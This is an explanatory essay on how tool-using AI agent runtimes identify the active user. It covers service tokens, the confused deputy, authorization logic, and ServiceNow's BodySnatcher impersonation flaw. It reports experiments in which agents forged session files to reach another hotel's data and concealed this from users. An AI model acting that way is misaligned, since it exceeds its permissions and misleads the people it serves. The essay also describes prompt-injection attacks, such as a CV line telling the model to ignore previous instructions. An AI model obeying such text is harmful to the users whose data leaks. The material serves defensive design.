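# Who is the active user? Principals, service tokens and trust in the runtimes of tool-using AI agents

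## Who takes part when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email, run a command or change a record. Access control determines which of these functions an agent may use, on which data, and for whom. Many agents serve a whole company, and their users have different permissions. For example, a payroll officer can read everyone's salary, while an engineer can read only her own. If both use the same assistant, the system must establish which of them each tool call is for so that it can apply the right permissions. The active user is the person the call is for, whose permissions should govern it.

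Engineers have no settled way of doing this yet. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how an agent should act "on behalf of" a person and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's.

### From a message to an action

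Suppose the engineer writes to her company's assistant, "Book me ten days of leave from 3 August." Her message goes first to the agent runtime, the program that passes messages to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model writes. The runtime sends the model her message along with the developer's instructions, the rest of the conversation so far and a description of each available tool.

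The model can only send text back. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". When a tool fits the request, the model's reply contains a structured block with the tool's name and arguments, such as `book_leave(employee="4417", start="2026-08-03", days=10)`. The runtime reads the block, runs the matching code, and sends the output back to the model along with everything that came before. The model may then write a second call, perhaps to notify the engineer's manager. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

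Nothing outside the conversation changes until the runtime runs the code. If a model writes a command to delete a database, nothing is deleted until the runtime executes it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which describes an authorization gateway for agents, locates the step from text to action at the tool call. An authorization layer, the component that allows or denies each tool call before it takes effect, belongs at this point. In the leave-booking example, it would act after the model has written `book_leave` and before the entry appears in the leave calendar.

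The model wrote the employee number in that call, as it did the other arguments, using whatever text it had. A more careful runtime would fill in the number itself from the chat account that sent the message. In both cases, the leave system receives a number and has to determine whether to accept it.

For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives the results afterwards. The developer's main decision is then whether to enable the tool. Runtimes reach many other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling the tools that a server offers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits. An MCP server and the runtime may belong to different organisations, and the server's owner has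 to decide whom to serve based on what arrives over the network.

### The three principals

A principal is a party that can make requests and hold permissions. Kodathala distinguishes three: the user, the agent runtime and the administrator. The language model is rightly left off the list, because it has no credential to show who it is and the gateway treats everything it writes as an untrusted request.

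The user is the person the agent acts for, or occasionally a system account that stands in for one. She logs in with a credential, such as a password, a security key or, in Kodathala's gateway, a secret key she receives at enrolment. With it she may request anything her role allows. She must not be able to act under a colleague's name. She must also not gain the runtime's own access just by talking to it, which is the easier requirement to get wrong.

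An agent runtime submits tool calls using a service token, a credential that identifies the calling program but not the person it is calling for. In a strict design, the runtime must not be able to choose the active user, because a runtime that can name any employee effectively has every employee's permissions. It also should not be able to read or change the rules that limit it, so Kodathala keeps the policy on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. Many systems are less strict, and some let the runtime name the user, in a few cases deliberately.

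Administrators use the control plane to issue credentials, set policy and read the audit record. They need a separate login that the runtime cannot access, since anyone who can issue a user's key can impersonate that user. Administrators should not be able to rewrite the audit record unnoticed, but the protection against this is weaker. Kodathala's gateway links each record to the one before it by a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, so that an edit to one record breaks every later link. However, someone who controls the entire database could recompute the chain, and only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would expose the change.

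Describing a tool call with three principals is a simplification. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties in a typical MCP deployment as a user, a host application, one or more clients and servers, one or more authorization servers (which issue tokens), and the databases and services behind them. The simplification matters little for identifying the active user, since most of these parties relay a request or vouch for it, and the permissions at stake still belong to one person. But the person's identity can be lost from the request at each extra hop.

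### What a credential shows

Authentication is how someone proves who they are. NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms defines it as proving possession and control of something, such as a password or a device, that belongs to a particular account. Authorization, which people often confuse with authentication, is the decision to grant access. An employee might authenticate once in the morning and then trigger hundreds of authorization decisions before lunch. A session is the continuing interaction that connects the two, starting with authentication and ending with a logout or a timeout. During the session, the user's software presents a secret to show that each new request belongs to the same login.

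A bearer token is a credential that, like a cloakroom ticket, works for whoever has it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, specifies that every holder can use the token in the same ways, without proving control of a cryptographic key.

A digital signature is harder to misuse. The signer computes it from the data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but nobody can sign a new message without the private key. An eavesdropper can still resend an old signed message, and NIST notes that signatures alone do not prevent such replay. A message authentication code serves a similar purpose but uses one secret key that both sides share. Anyone who can check a code can also produce one, so it cannot settle a dispute over which side wrote the message. The user "signatures" in Kodathala's gateway are message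 authentication codes.

Service tokens are often bearer tokens, and they identify no person because of how programs obtain them. OAuth is a standard that lets a person give a program access to data held elsewhere. Normally the person approves, and the program exchanges that approval for a token. Jones and Hardt also allow for a program to receive a token by presenting its own credentials, without anyone's approval. No user took part in issuing that token, so it contains no evidence about one, and using it adds none. The assistant presents the same token when it books the engineer's leave and when it looks up a salary for the payroll officer, so the receiving system gets identical credentials for two people with very different permissions.

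Even the program's identity depends on the token staying secret. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 article on agent identity, warns that bearer tokens and static API keys (fixed passwords for programs) "do not prove identity", and that developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Newer schemes tie a token to a key that the program holds, which makes a stolen token much less useful, but they still identify only a program.

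Some people give the agent their own password. The right permissions then apply, but nobody can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

### Text from strangers

All this matters more because the model reads web pages, emails, shared files and the output of earlier tool calls as well as what its users write. Someone can therefore place text where the model will read it in order to change what the model does, which is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.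 He can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

SQL injection, the older attack in the title, hides database commands in an ordinary form field. Programmers can stop it completely by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. Language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token, a fragment of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

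Training helps models refuse dangerous tool calls, but unevenly. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from a red-teaming study of live agents, running each attack five times and counting a failure if the model wrote the dangerous tool call in any run. Among the 14 models that completed all eight attacks, refusal rates ranged from 100% for Anthropic's Fable 5 to 38% for two others. With only eight attacks and such a harsh failure criterion, the exact percentages mean little, but the spread is wide enough that a company would be unwise to rely on its choice of model in place of an access check.

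Security designers draw a trust boundary between the components they assume will work and those whose failure the design must withstand. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side, trusted data on the other, and checks where data crosses. Kodathala puts only the gateway and its databases on the trusted side, leaving the model's context, every document the model reads, every call it writes and the runtime itself on the untrusted side. The runtime is untrusted even if the company's own engineers wrote it, because it carries out what the model writes, and strangers can influence what the model writes.

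### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, kept in a directory called SYSX, and name a file for its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX and gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

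The company's billing file, (SYSX)BILL, was in the same directory. One customer learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy finds that the obvious repairs fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse to write to every file in SYSX, because some people may have legitimate access there. Banning writes to the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the ban for each new one. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not indicate which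 one it was using for a given write. The compiler is a confused deputy, a program led to use its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a definition. Write a privilege as a pair (o, r), an operation on a resource, and let Priv(p) be the set of privileges that principal p holds. A user U and a deputy D produce a confused deputy when four things are true:

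1. (o, r) is not in Priv(U).
2. (o, r) is in Priv(D).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

The company's assistant is in the same position as the compiler. Its service token lets it read every salary record, because the payroll staff need it to. The engineer asks what her manager earns. The runtime queries the salary database with its own token, the database finds that the token permits the query, and the figure appears in the chat. All four conditions hold, with "read" for o and the manager's salary record for r. The engineer got the figure just by asking, without hidden text or a stolen password. Instructing the assistant to discuss pay only with payroll staff might have prevented this, depending on the model and how she worded the question.

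Booth and colleagues raise the subtler question of how to determine whether a user may see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources. For example, a member of a two-person team who learns the team's average salary can work out what the other member earns.

Prompt injection gives people without the necessary permissions a second way to obtain data. Suppose the payroll officer asks the assistant to summarise a CV, and hidden text in the CV tells the model to email the salary table to an outside address. Whoever wrote the CV has no right to read salaries, but the payroll officer is the active user and does, so a check against her permissions would allow the read. Kodathala concedes that although tying each call to the right user stops an attacker who needs someone else's permissions, an injection that works within the active user's own permissions is restricted only by further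 rules on what she may do, such as a list of approved email recipients.

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends that designers stop hoping to cure it and instead put fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do. Hardy's colleagues tried a similar approach. They added a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using, so that an attempt to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. (Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and permit its use, because programs soon needed more than two authorities.) Similarly, the assistant would query salaries on the engineer's authority, and the database would refuse. But Tymshare's operating system could establish for itself which customer had started the compiler, whereas an authorization layer behind an agent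 runtime often receives only a service token and a name that the runtime supplies.

Before an authorization layer lets a tool call through, it must determine who is making the request and whether that person may use this tool with these arguments. The request may come from the engineer, the payroll officer, or a stranger whose text the model has read. If the layer misidentifies the requester, it can disclose the manager's salary even when the company's access rules are excellent.

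## Why an agent runtime's word about its user is not proof

When an agent runtime sends the leave system a request to book ten days off for employee 4417, the service token in the request identifies only the runtime. The employee number is a runtime claim, a statement about the active user that nothing outside the runtime confirms.

Most claims a runtime makes about its user are probably true. But a system that accepts them gives the runtime much more authority than the system's access rules appear to grant, and a logic from the early 1990s shows how much more.

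### "Says" and "controls"

The logic comes mainly from researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation, who had a similar problem with workstations. After a person logged in, the workstation requested her files from a file server on the network. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), and Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), worked out what the file server could conclude from such a request.

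In the logic, "A says s" means that principal A makes the statement s, which can be a request. Programs and cryptographic keys can "say" things in this technical sense, as people can. "A controls s" is an abbreviation for

(A says s) → s

where the arrow means "if … then". It expresses trust in A about s: if A makes the request, the server grants it. An access control list for s is a list of the principals that control s.

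Call the engineer from the leave-booking example Alice, call the runtime R, and let s be "book Alice ten days of leave from 3 August". Alice controls s, so the leave system should make the booking if Alice says s. But what it has received is

R says (Alice says s).

Abadi and colleagues call this quoting, and write R|Alice for the compound principal "R quoting Alice". A quotation does not establish that the quoted person said anything, because the principal quoting her, as Lampson and colleagues put it, "could be mistaken or lying". To get from the quotation to the booking, the leave system needs an extra assumption:

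1. R says (Alice says s). The service token shows this.
2. R controls (Alice says s). This is the extra assumption, that R is right about what Alice says.
3. Therefore Alice says s.
4. Alice controls s. This is on the access control list.
5. Therefore s, and the leave system books the leave.

Without the assumption about R, the argument never gets past the runtime's own claim.

Suppose the leave system accepts every claim the runtime makes. It then assumes that R controls (U says s) for every user U and every request s. R can quote anyone, because a sender can put any name in its own message. So if even one user is allowed to make a request, R can name that user and the system will grant it. R therefore has the combined authority of all the users, even if it appears on no access control list. R's own requests don't count as Alice's until R quotes her, but an attacker who controls R can make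 it do that.

Other safeguards tend to assume that the user has already been identified correctly. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits how much authority passes to the agent. Limits on what each user delegates do little good if the runtime can choose which user it acts for. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a check that an agent's instructions come from authenticated sources, but leaves it to an ordinary login system to establish which sources those are.

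### What a user can prove

Abadi and colleagues describe a workstation that sends a file server a signed request along with the user's name. They call this "delegation without certificates" and write that it "can hardly be considered satisfactory in general". The signature is evidence that the workstation made the request in the user's name, but not that she authorised it to act for her. They prefer that she use her own key to sign a delegation certificate stating that the workstation is her delegate.

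Such a certificate is a user proof, meaning evidence of the active user that the runtime can pass on but cannot make. It doesn't matter how the certificate reaches the server. Lampson and colleagues point out that you can fetch a digitally signed message from an untrusted place and be as confident about who signed it as if it came from a trusted one.

Still, a delegation certificate does not prove that Alice made a particular request. Alice has said that R may act for her, but only R has said that she wants ten days of leave. R could present the same certificate with a request she never made. Gallo argues more generally that even a token that only its rightful holder can use does not show that a particular use of it continues the request the holder is supposed to be serving. Unless Alice signs s herself, the leave system must rely on R to conclude that Alice says s.

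Short-lived delegations leave less time for misuse. Lampson and colleagues suggest that a delegation last about 30 minutes, after which the delegate must ask for a new one. The workstation also erases its temporary login key when the user logs out, so it can no longer renew its authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies the logic's "speaks for" relation to AI agents and adds delegations that hold only under stated conditions, or that agents can pass on only a fixed number of times.

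### How a runtime claim comes to be false

An attacker who takes over the runtime's host can write any name into the user field. Kodathala lists several recent ways attackers could gain this access. A flaw in a popular coding agent let a malicious code repository run commands when the agent opened it. People also downloaded backdoored builds of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, about 47,000 times in the three hours the builds were available. Checks inside the runtime are of little use against such an attacker, who can remove them.

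Someone who steals the service token can also send false claims about the user from his own computer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that tying the token to one program protects against this only as well as the system can verify which program is which.

Claims can also be false without an attacker. In some systems the language model fills in the user field, though it may not know who the user is. Shanto and Ramanan (2026), in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools*, built an assistant that produces cryptographic proofs about clinical trial data. In one configuration, the model was supposed to give the tools the user's identity, but nobody had told it who the user was. The model, Qwen 3 32B, left the field out of 300 calls and invented a placeholder in 20 others. All 20 failed because no such users existed. If an invented identity had matched a real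 account, it could have tied a proof to someone else's data.

Shanto and Ramanan then put the identity in the prompt. Across three models, 344 of 349 calls carried the correct identity and the other five omitted it. Giving the model the correct identity fixed nearly all of the accidental errors, but the experiment did not include attackers.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents working for someone who had access to three hotels' data and was currently working on one of them. The tool let the model name a hotel, and the server checked that the person was entitled to see its data. In one attack, a message disguised as a system directive told the model to fetch another hotel's figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini obeyed in all 36 of their trials, while Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused in all 28 of theirs. The server's check didn't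 block the requests because the person was entitled to see all three hotels' data. A model that fills in a user field is open to the same attack, and a server that accepts any user's name from the runtime has even less to check the name against.

LangChain's developer guide *How to pass run time values to tools* recommends that the application set the user ID and that the model have no control over it. This is good advice, but the ID is still a runtime claim, even though ordinary code writes it.

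Ordinary code can mix people up too. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) records a flaw in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the official TypeScript SDK for the Model Context Protocol. If a server reused one connection object for several clients, data could leak between them. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) traces part of the problem to messages from different clients that had the same ID number, which made the server send responses to the wrong client. A runtime that confused its sessions in a similar way would put the wrong user's name on a request, and all its credentials would still be valid.

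A runtime's claim can identify the right user but misstate what she asked for. Some agents hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's Claude Code, the sub-agent's first request is a prompt written by the parent agent, placed where the user's messages are supposed to go. If the runtime then tells a tool that Alice made this request, it attributes a model's words to her.

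Takeovers and stolen tokens require an attacker, but a session can be confused without one, and a model can fill in the wrong user with or without one. A company that vets its staff and guards its servers can therefore still send false claims about its users, and its logs may not reveal them. In the hotel experiment, some agents used a neighbouring trial's session file, and the server recorded their actions under that trial. As a result, one Claude trial appeared to have obeyed an injection that it had resisted.

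### How much an attacker gains

Exposure is the set of permissions an attacker gains by taking over the runtime or stealing its service token. Let Priv(u) be the permissions of user u. If the system accepts the runtime's claims about who its user is, the exposure is the union of Priv(u) over all users, because the attacker can claim to act for any of them.

If the system requires user proofs, the attacker can act only for users whose unexpired proofs the runtime holds. The exposure is the union of Priv(u) over those users, or less if a proof covers only some of a user's permissions. If users must sign each exact tool call, including its arguments, the exposure is limited to signed calls that the system has not yet carried out. The attacker can submit, delay or discard these calls, but can't alter them or add new ones.

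For example, suppose a company has 300 employees who use the same assistant. Each may read her own salary record and book her own leave, which makes 600 permissions. One of the 300 is a payroll officer, who may also read everyone else's salary record. Four people are active when an attacker takes over the runtime, the runtime holds unexpired proofs only for them, and one of them has just signed a leave booking. The attacker gains the following numbers of permissions:

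| What the system requires | If the four are engineers | If one of the four is the payroll officer |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime claims | 600 | 600 |
| User proofs | 8 | 304 |
| User-signed actions | 1 | 1 |

When four engineers are active, user proofs reduce the exposure from 600 permissions to two per engineer. If one of the four is the payroll officer instead, the attacker can read all 300 salary records but can still book leave for only four people. The number of active users is therefore a poor guide to exposure when some of them have wide permissions. Baig and colleagues found the same in their hotel system. Most people had access to little, but an agent working for the operator of a large portfolio could reach every hotel in that portfolio.

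An attacker who steals only the service token still gains all 600 permissions under runtime claims. He gains none under the other two designs, provided that the token has no permissions of its own and the users' proofs are not stored next to it.

These figures describe a single moment. If proofs last eight hours and 90 people have used the assistant since morning, the runtime may hold 90 proofs even though only four people are typing. An attacker who stays hidden can also collect new proofs as more people log in. User proofs work best when they expire quickly and when the company notices break-ins promptly, though noticing break-ins is harder to arrange.

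Developers were getting similar advice before agents were common. Microsoft (2024) warned that if an application authenticates with a service identity, an attacker can try one parameter after another and extract every user's information. With the user's own credentials, an injected request cannot reach other users' data. Firebase's *Securing AI agents and tool calls* (2025) likewise recommends that a tool that fetches a user's notes call the backend with the user's credential rather than a highly privileged account.

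User-signed actions have the smallest exposure, but an agent that makes 20 tool calls needs 20 signatures, and people who sign that often will probably stop reading what they sign. The user also needs to see each action on a device the runtime doesn't control, or an attacker could show her one booking and have her sign another. Signing each message, as users of Kodathala's gateway do, is less work, but the signature covers only what the user wrote, not the tool calls the model then chooses.

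### Web servers have done this for decades

A good objection is that other systems require the same kind of trust, so there is no clear reason to single out the agent runtime. An online shop typically connects to its database with a single account, and its web server specifies which customer's orders to fetch. The database receives a service credential and a customer number, much as the leave system does, and few people find this alarming. Every alternative also requires trusting some intermediary. A signed token can't be relied on if someone takes over the system that signs it, and Kodathala acknowledges that a compromised gateway host would defeat his own design.

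The objection is right that a company may choose to trust an intermediary, and the logic allows for this. The company can put R|Alice on the access control list and then act when R quotes Alice. Abadi and colleagues even describe a case where the intermediary deserves more access than the user. A file server might let a trusted machine read a program that the user may only run, relying on the machine not to show her the contents.

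But this makes R part of what Lampson and colleagues call the trusted computing base, the small amount of hardware and software on which security depends. The company should be as careful with R as with its login system, and expect to lose everything in the union if R fails. It can also trust R about some requests and not others. If the company in the example accepted runtime claims for leave bookings but required user proofs for salaries, an attacker who stole the service token could tamper with 300 people's leave bookings but could not see anyone's salary.

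Whether R deserves this trust depends on what determines the name it sends. Baig and colleagues argue that the web server's arrangement rests on a rarely stated assumption that the program's code determines which customer it names, so an attacker must change the code or steal the credential to change the name. The assumption fails if a language model chooses the name, because the model's choice depends on text that strangers can write.

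A runtime can sometimes be trusted to identify its user. If ordinary code copies the user ID from the login session and the model cannot change it, the runtime is in much the same position as a web server. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) places the runtime and its tools inside the trust boundary and the model outside it, and assumes that the attacker controls content but not code. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime with built-in policy checks, also treats the runtime's enforcement code as trusted and does not try to defend against a fully compromised host. These assumptions are reasonable for an assistant whose tools only search documents and book leave.

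Trusting what a runtime reports about its user is much harder to defend when the agent can run commands. A web server does not normally execute programs written on the spot from its visitors' text, but many agent runtimes do something close to this. If the model's commands can reach the file where the runtime records its current user, the model can change the user without touching the user field.

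In one version of their experiment, Baig and colleagues removed the hotel from the tool's arguments, so that the model could no longer name one, and had the server read it from a session file. Many of the agents had a shell, a tool for running commands, and could write to that file. The agents received an ordinary-sounding request to compare hotels, with no instruction to tamper with anything. In 12 of 56 trials, they forged the session information and obtained another hotel's data. Seven overwrote the file they had been given, five created a new one, and none mentioned the forgery in the answer to the user.

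Eleven of the 12 forgeries came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one from GPT-5.4-mini. The Claude and GPT-5.6 models never forged the file, even when they had a shell. The file was unprotected plain text, whereas the deployed hotel system uses a signed token that an agent cannot forge. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents tamper with real systems, but it shows that a runtime can take the user's identity from its own records, as LangChain recommends, and still be wrong because the model has edited those records.

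Some runtimes also lack the checks that make a web server trustworthy. *SudoBench* (2026) audited the code of four related agent runtimes and found none that checked tool calls against the user's permissions. The model made every authorization decision, except for a few tools reserved for the owner.

A runtime that executes a model's output therefore belongs inside the trust boundary only if the model's tools cannot reach the service token, the session records or the code that fills in the user field. Even then, the company must be able to withstand the full exposure if that trust is misplaced. A team of five who can all read the same files risks little by trusting its runtime to identify the user, because an attacker who gets one person's permissions already has everyone's. In the 300-person company, the same trust lets anyone who steals the service token read every salary record.

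## ServiceNow's Virtual Agent: a shared secret and an email address

ServiceNow sells a platform on which large organisations run IT help desks and other internal services. Until October 2025, a program that held one particular password could identify itself as any employee of a company that used ServiceNow's AI agents, and ServiceNow's software would treat its messages as that employee's. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found the flaw and called it BodySnatcher. It is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420.

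The flaw combined two mistakes, and neither involved a language model. AI agents mattered because they greatly increased what an impersonator could do.

### How outside chat programs reached Virtual Agent

Virtual Agent is ServiceNow's chatbot. Originally, it matched each message to a "topic", a workflow that a developer had written for one task, such as resetting a password, and it could do only what these workflows allowed. The Virtual Agent API let employees use topics from other chat programs, such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Alice, the engineer, could order a laptop through Slack without logging in to ServiceNow.

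Every outside program sent its messages to the same API. AppOmni explains that ServiceNow kept a provider record for each program, which specified how to authenticate it and how to translate its messages. One authentication method, Message Auth, checked a static secret sent with each request. This secret was a service token, so it could identify the company's Slack integration but not Alice.

ServiceNow used account linking to identify the user, a process that Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes in a guide to the API. Virtual Agent first authenticates the provider. If that succeeds, it looks for a ServiceNow profile with the email address from the calling program's request and links the user to that profile. The rest of the conversation runs under that user's account.

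The email address is a runtime claim, though often a reasonable one to accept, because Slack has already logged Alice in and an honest integration passes on her address. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* (2026) describes a user whose two addresses match as "linked (authenticated)", but any authentication took place when Alice logged in to Slack, not when the addresses were matched.

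The source of the address also matters. The sample script in the same documentation reads it from a field that holds a Microsoft login name, apparently in a reply from Microsoft's servers. In that arrangement, the company that logged the user in also supplies her address, whereas over the Virtual Agent API, whoever sends the request supplies it.

### Two separate errors

Now Assist AI Agents is ServiceNow's application for running AI agents on its platform. Version 5.0.24 added providers so that external AI agents could communicate with those inside ServiceNow. Like some older chat integrations, these providers used a static secret and automatic account linking.

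The first error was that ServiceNow shipped the new providers with the same secret for every customer. Normally, a customer's own administrator creates the token, as ServiceNow's *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication* (2025) describes. With the new providers, someone who learned the secret at one company could use it at any other company where the providers were active. The secret therefore no longer identified the calling program or even its owner.

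This error alone gave an attacker little access. AppOmni notes that Virtual Agent still treated someone who had only the secret as an unauthenticated user.

The second error was in the account linking, where the new providers required only the email address of an existing account. A caller who had the secret and supplied an administrator's address was treated as that administrator for the rest of the conversation. Work email addresses are easy to find, and many companies form them from the employee's name.

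In the notation used earlier, ServiceNow's linking rule trusted R to quote any user, and the shared secret let far too many people act as R. AppOmni's summary that an attacker needed "only an email address" omits the secret, but the secret was not much of an obstacle because the same one shipped to every customer.

Trusting an email address can cause the same problem without a shared secret. *AuraForge* (2026), which is about training coding agents to write secure software, describes a 2025 flaw in Sentry, a service that tracks errors in programs. When someone first arrived through a company login system with the email address of an existing Sentry account, Sentry asked whether to link the login to that account. The code then checked that the account was real, when it should have checked that the person clicking "confirm" was logged in to it. An attacker who could get a login system to assert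 a victim's email address could take over the victim's account. All four attempted solutions that *AuraForge* examines required the person confirming to be logged in, but none checked that they were logged in as the account's owner.

### Why multi-factor login and single sign-on did not help

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second piece of evidence at login, such as a code from the user's phone. Single sign-on (SSO) sends people to one central login page for many applications. Both protect the login step, which automatic account linking was designed to let users skip.

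An attacker using the new providers therefore never had to enter an authentication code. Issuing a security key to every administrator would not have made this attack any harder. MFA and SSO worked as designed, but on a different route into the platform, so the attacker could "bypass" them, as AppOmni puts it, without exploiting a weakness in either.

### What AI agents added

At first, impersonation alone posed only a limited phishing risk. AppOmni found that an attacker could message a company's human support staff in an administrator's name, perhaps asking them to create an account for a contractor. But the attacker never saw the replies, because they went to an address the company had set in advance.

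The same channel could also start AI agents. ServiceNow's separate API for outside agents required a ServiceNow account, but it only converted requests into Virtual Agent's format and put them in Virtual Agent's queue. The older API also put requests in that queue and, with the new providers, required only the shared secret.

Costello found that an agent could run outside testing even on a channel where no one had enabled Now Assist, contrary to what customers generally understood. The agent only had to be active, and the user the caller named had to have the necessary permissions.

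In separate research on the same platform, AppOmni found that Now Assist agents run by default with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. This is normally a good rule, but here it gave the attacker all the permissions of the impersonated user.

ServiceNow supplied customers with example agents, one of which could create records in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records. In his test, Costello started without an account on the system. He impersonated an administrator and had this agent create an account with full administrator rights, then logged in to it.

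The agent was set to ask for confirmation before creating a record, but it asked in the conversation the attacker had opened, so the attacker could confirm his own request. This kind of confirmation is useful when a model has misunderstood its user, but not when the software has misidentified who the user is.

Costello also rejects the idea that compulsory SSO would have contained the damage by keeping the attacker out of the new account. An agent that can create any record can also change the login settings or open a way in that needs no login. In TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, he said the harm grows with the number of active agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive actions, including those nobody uses any more.

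### Disclosure and repair

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that that day's update covered most ServiceNow-hosted instances. ServiceNow also gave patches to partners and self-hosted customers, who had to install them. The fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

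ServiceNow disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026. MITRE's catalogue entry, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". That classification fits the example agent well but the impersonation less well, since an administrator's privileges were excessive only because the caller was not the administrator.

According to Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow said that it was "not aware" of anyone exploiting the flaw against its customers. This is probably true, but the evidence behind it may be thin. Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether someone impersonated the user who started a conversation. An investigator would have to look for indirect signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar IP address or a new account with an outside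 email address. (ServiceNow had a different API flaw in 2026, which attackers apparently did use to get at customer data, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*, reported that June.)

According to AppOmni, ServiceNow immediately replaced the providers' secrets and removed the powerful example agent. These changes broke the attack Costello had demonstrated. AppOmni calls them "point-in-time fixes" because customers can build equally powerful agents and set up other providers that link accounts by email address alone.

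### Would a different secret for each customer have been enough?

Suppose that ServiceNow had made only the first error good and given each customer its own secret. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Secret | What account linking requires | What an attacker needs | Whom he can act as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all customers | Email address | The one secret | Any user at any customer with these providers |
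| Different for each customer | Email address | That customer's secret | Any user at that customer |
| Same for all customers | Email address and second factor | The one secret and a user's second factor | Only users whose second factor he has |
| Different for each customer | Email address and second factor | That customer's secret and a user's second factor | Only users at that customer whose second factor he has |

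A separate secret for each company would have stopped the attack as Costello demonstrated it. An attacker could no longer have carried a secret from one company to the next, and a stranger with no access to a company's systems would have had to steal its secret first. But within one company, whoever held the secret could still have claimed to be any user.

Unique secrets also leak. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. It also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. These are not ServiceNow's secrets, and people who publish code openly may be less careful with secrets than a large company is. The findings are still evidence that a design should not depend on a static secret staying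 secret for years.

Authenticating the calling program more strongly would not solve this either, because it still would not identify the person. According to ServiceNow's *Review the inbound REST endpoint and configure inbound authentication* (2026), a program can authenticate with OAuth, but account linking requires a static or hashed token whether or not OAuth is also used.

AppOmni recommends requiring MFA when an account is linked, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage even if the attacker had the shared secret. ServiceNow already had this option. For text-message conversations, it documents a setting that requires the user to enter a PIN and a one-time code before Virtual Agent links her account. If she fails, she can continue only as a guest. She must also authenticate again before acting on a notification, such as one about a change to a support ticket. AppOmni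 warns that selecting MFA in the provider record is not enough, because the linking script must also contain the code for the check.

A second factor is much closer to a user proof, because a program that holds only the provider's secret cannot produce Alice's code. The proof is still incomplete if she types the code into the chat program, because an attacker who had taken over that program could wait for her to link her account and then send his own requests in her session. But he could impersonate only people who used the program while he controlled it, so he could not simply pick the administrator from the staff directory.

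Another option is to prevent the calling program from naming a user at all. In Shinde's set-up guide for ServiceNow's newer agent-to-agent connection, the administrator registers the outside program with OAuth and assigns it one fixed ServiceNow user. A stolen credential then grants only that user's permissions. But ServiceNow can no longer distinguish between the people using the program, which can make the program a confused deputy.

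## Microsoft's actor tokens: services that could name any user

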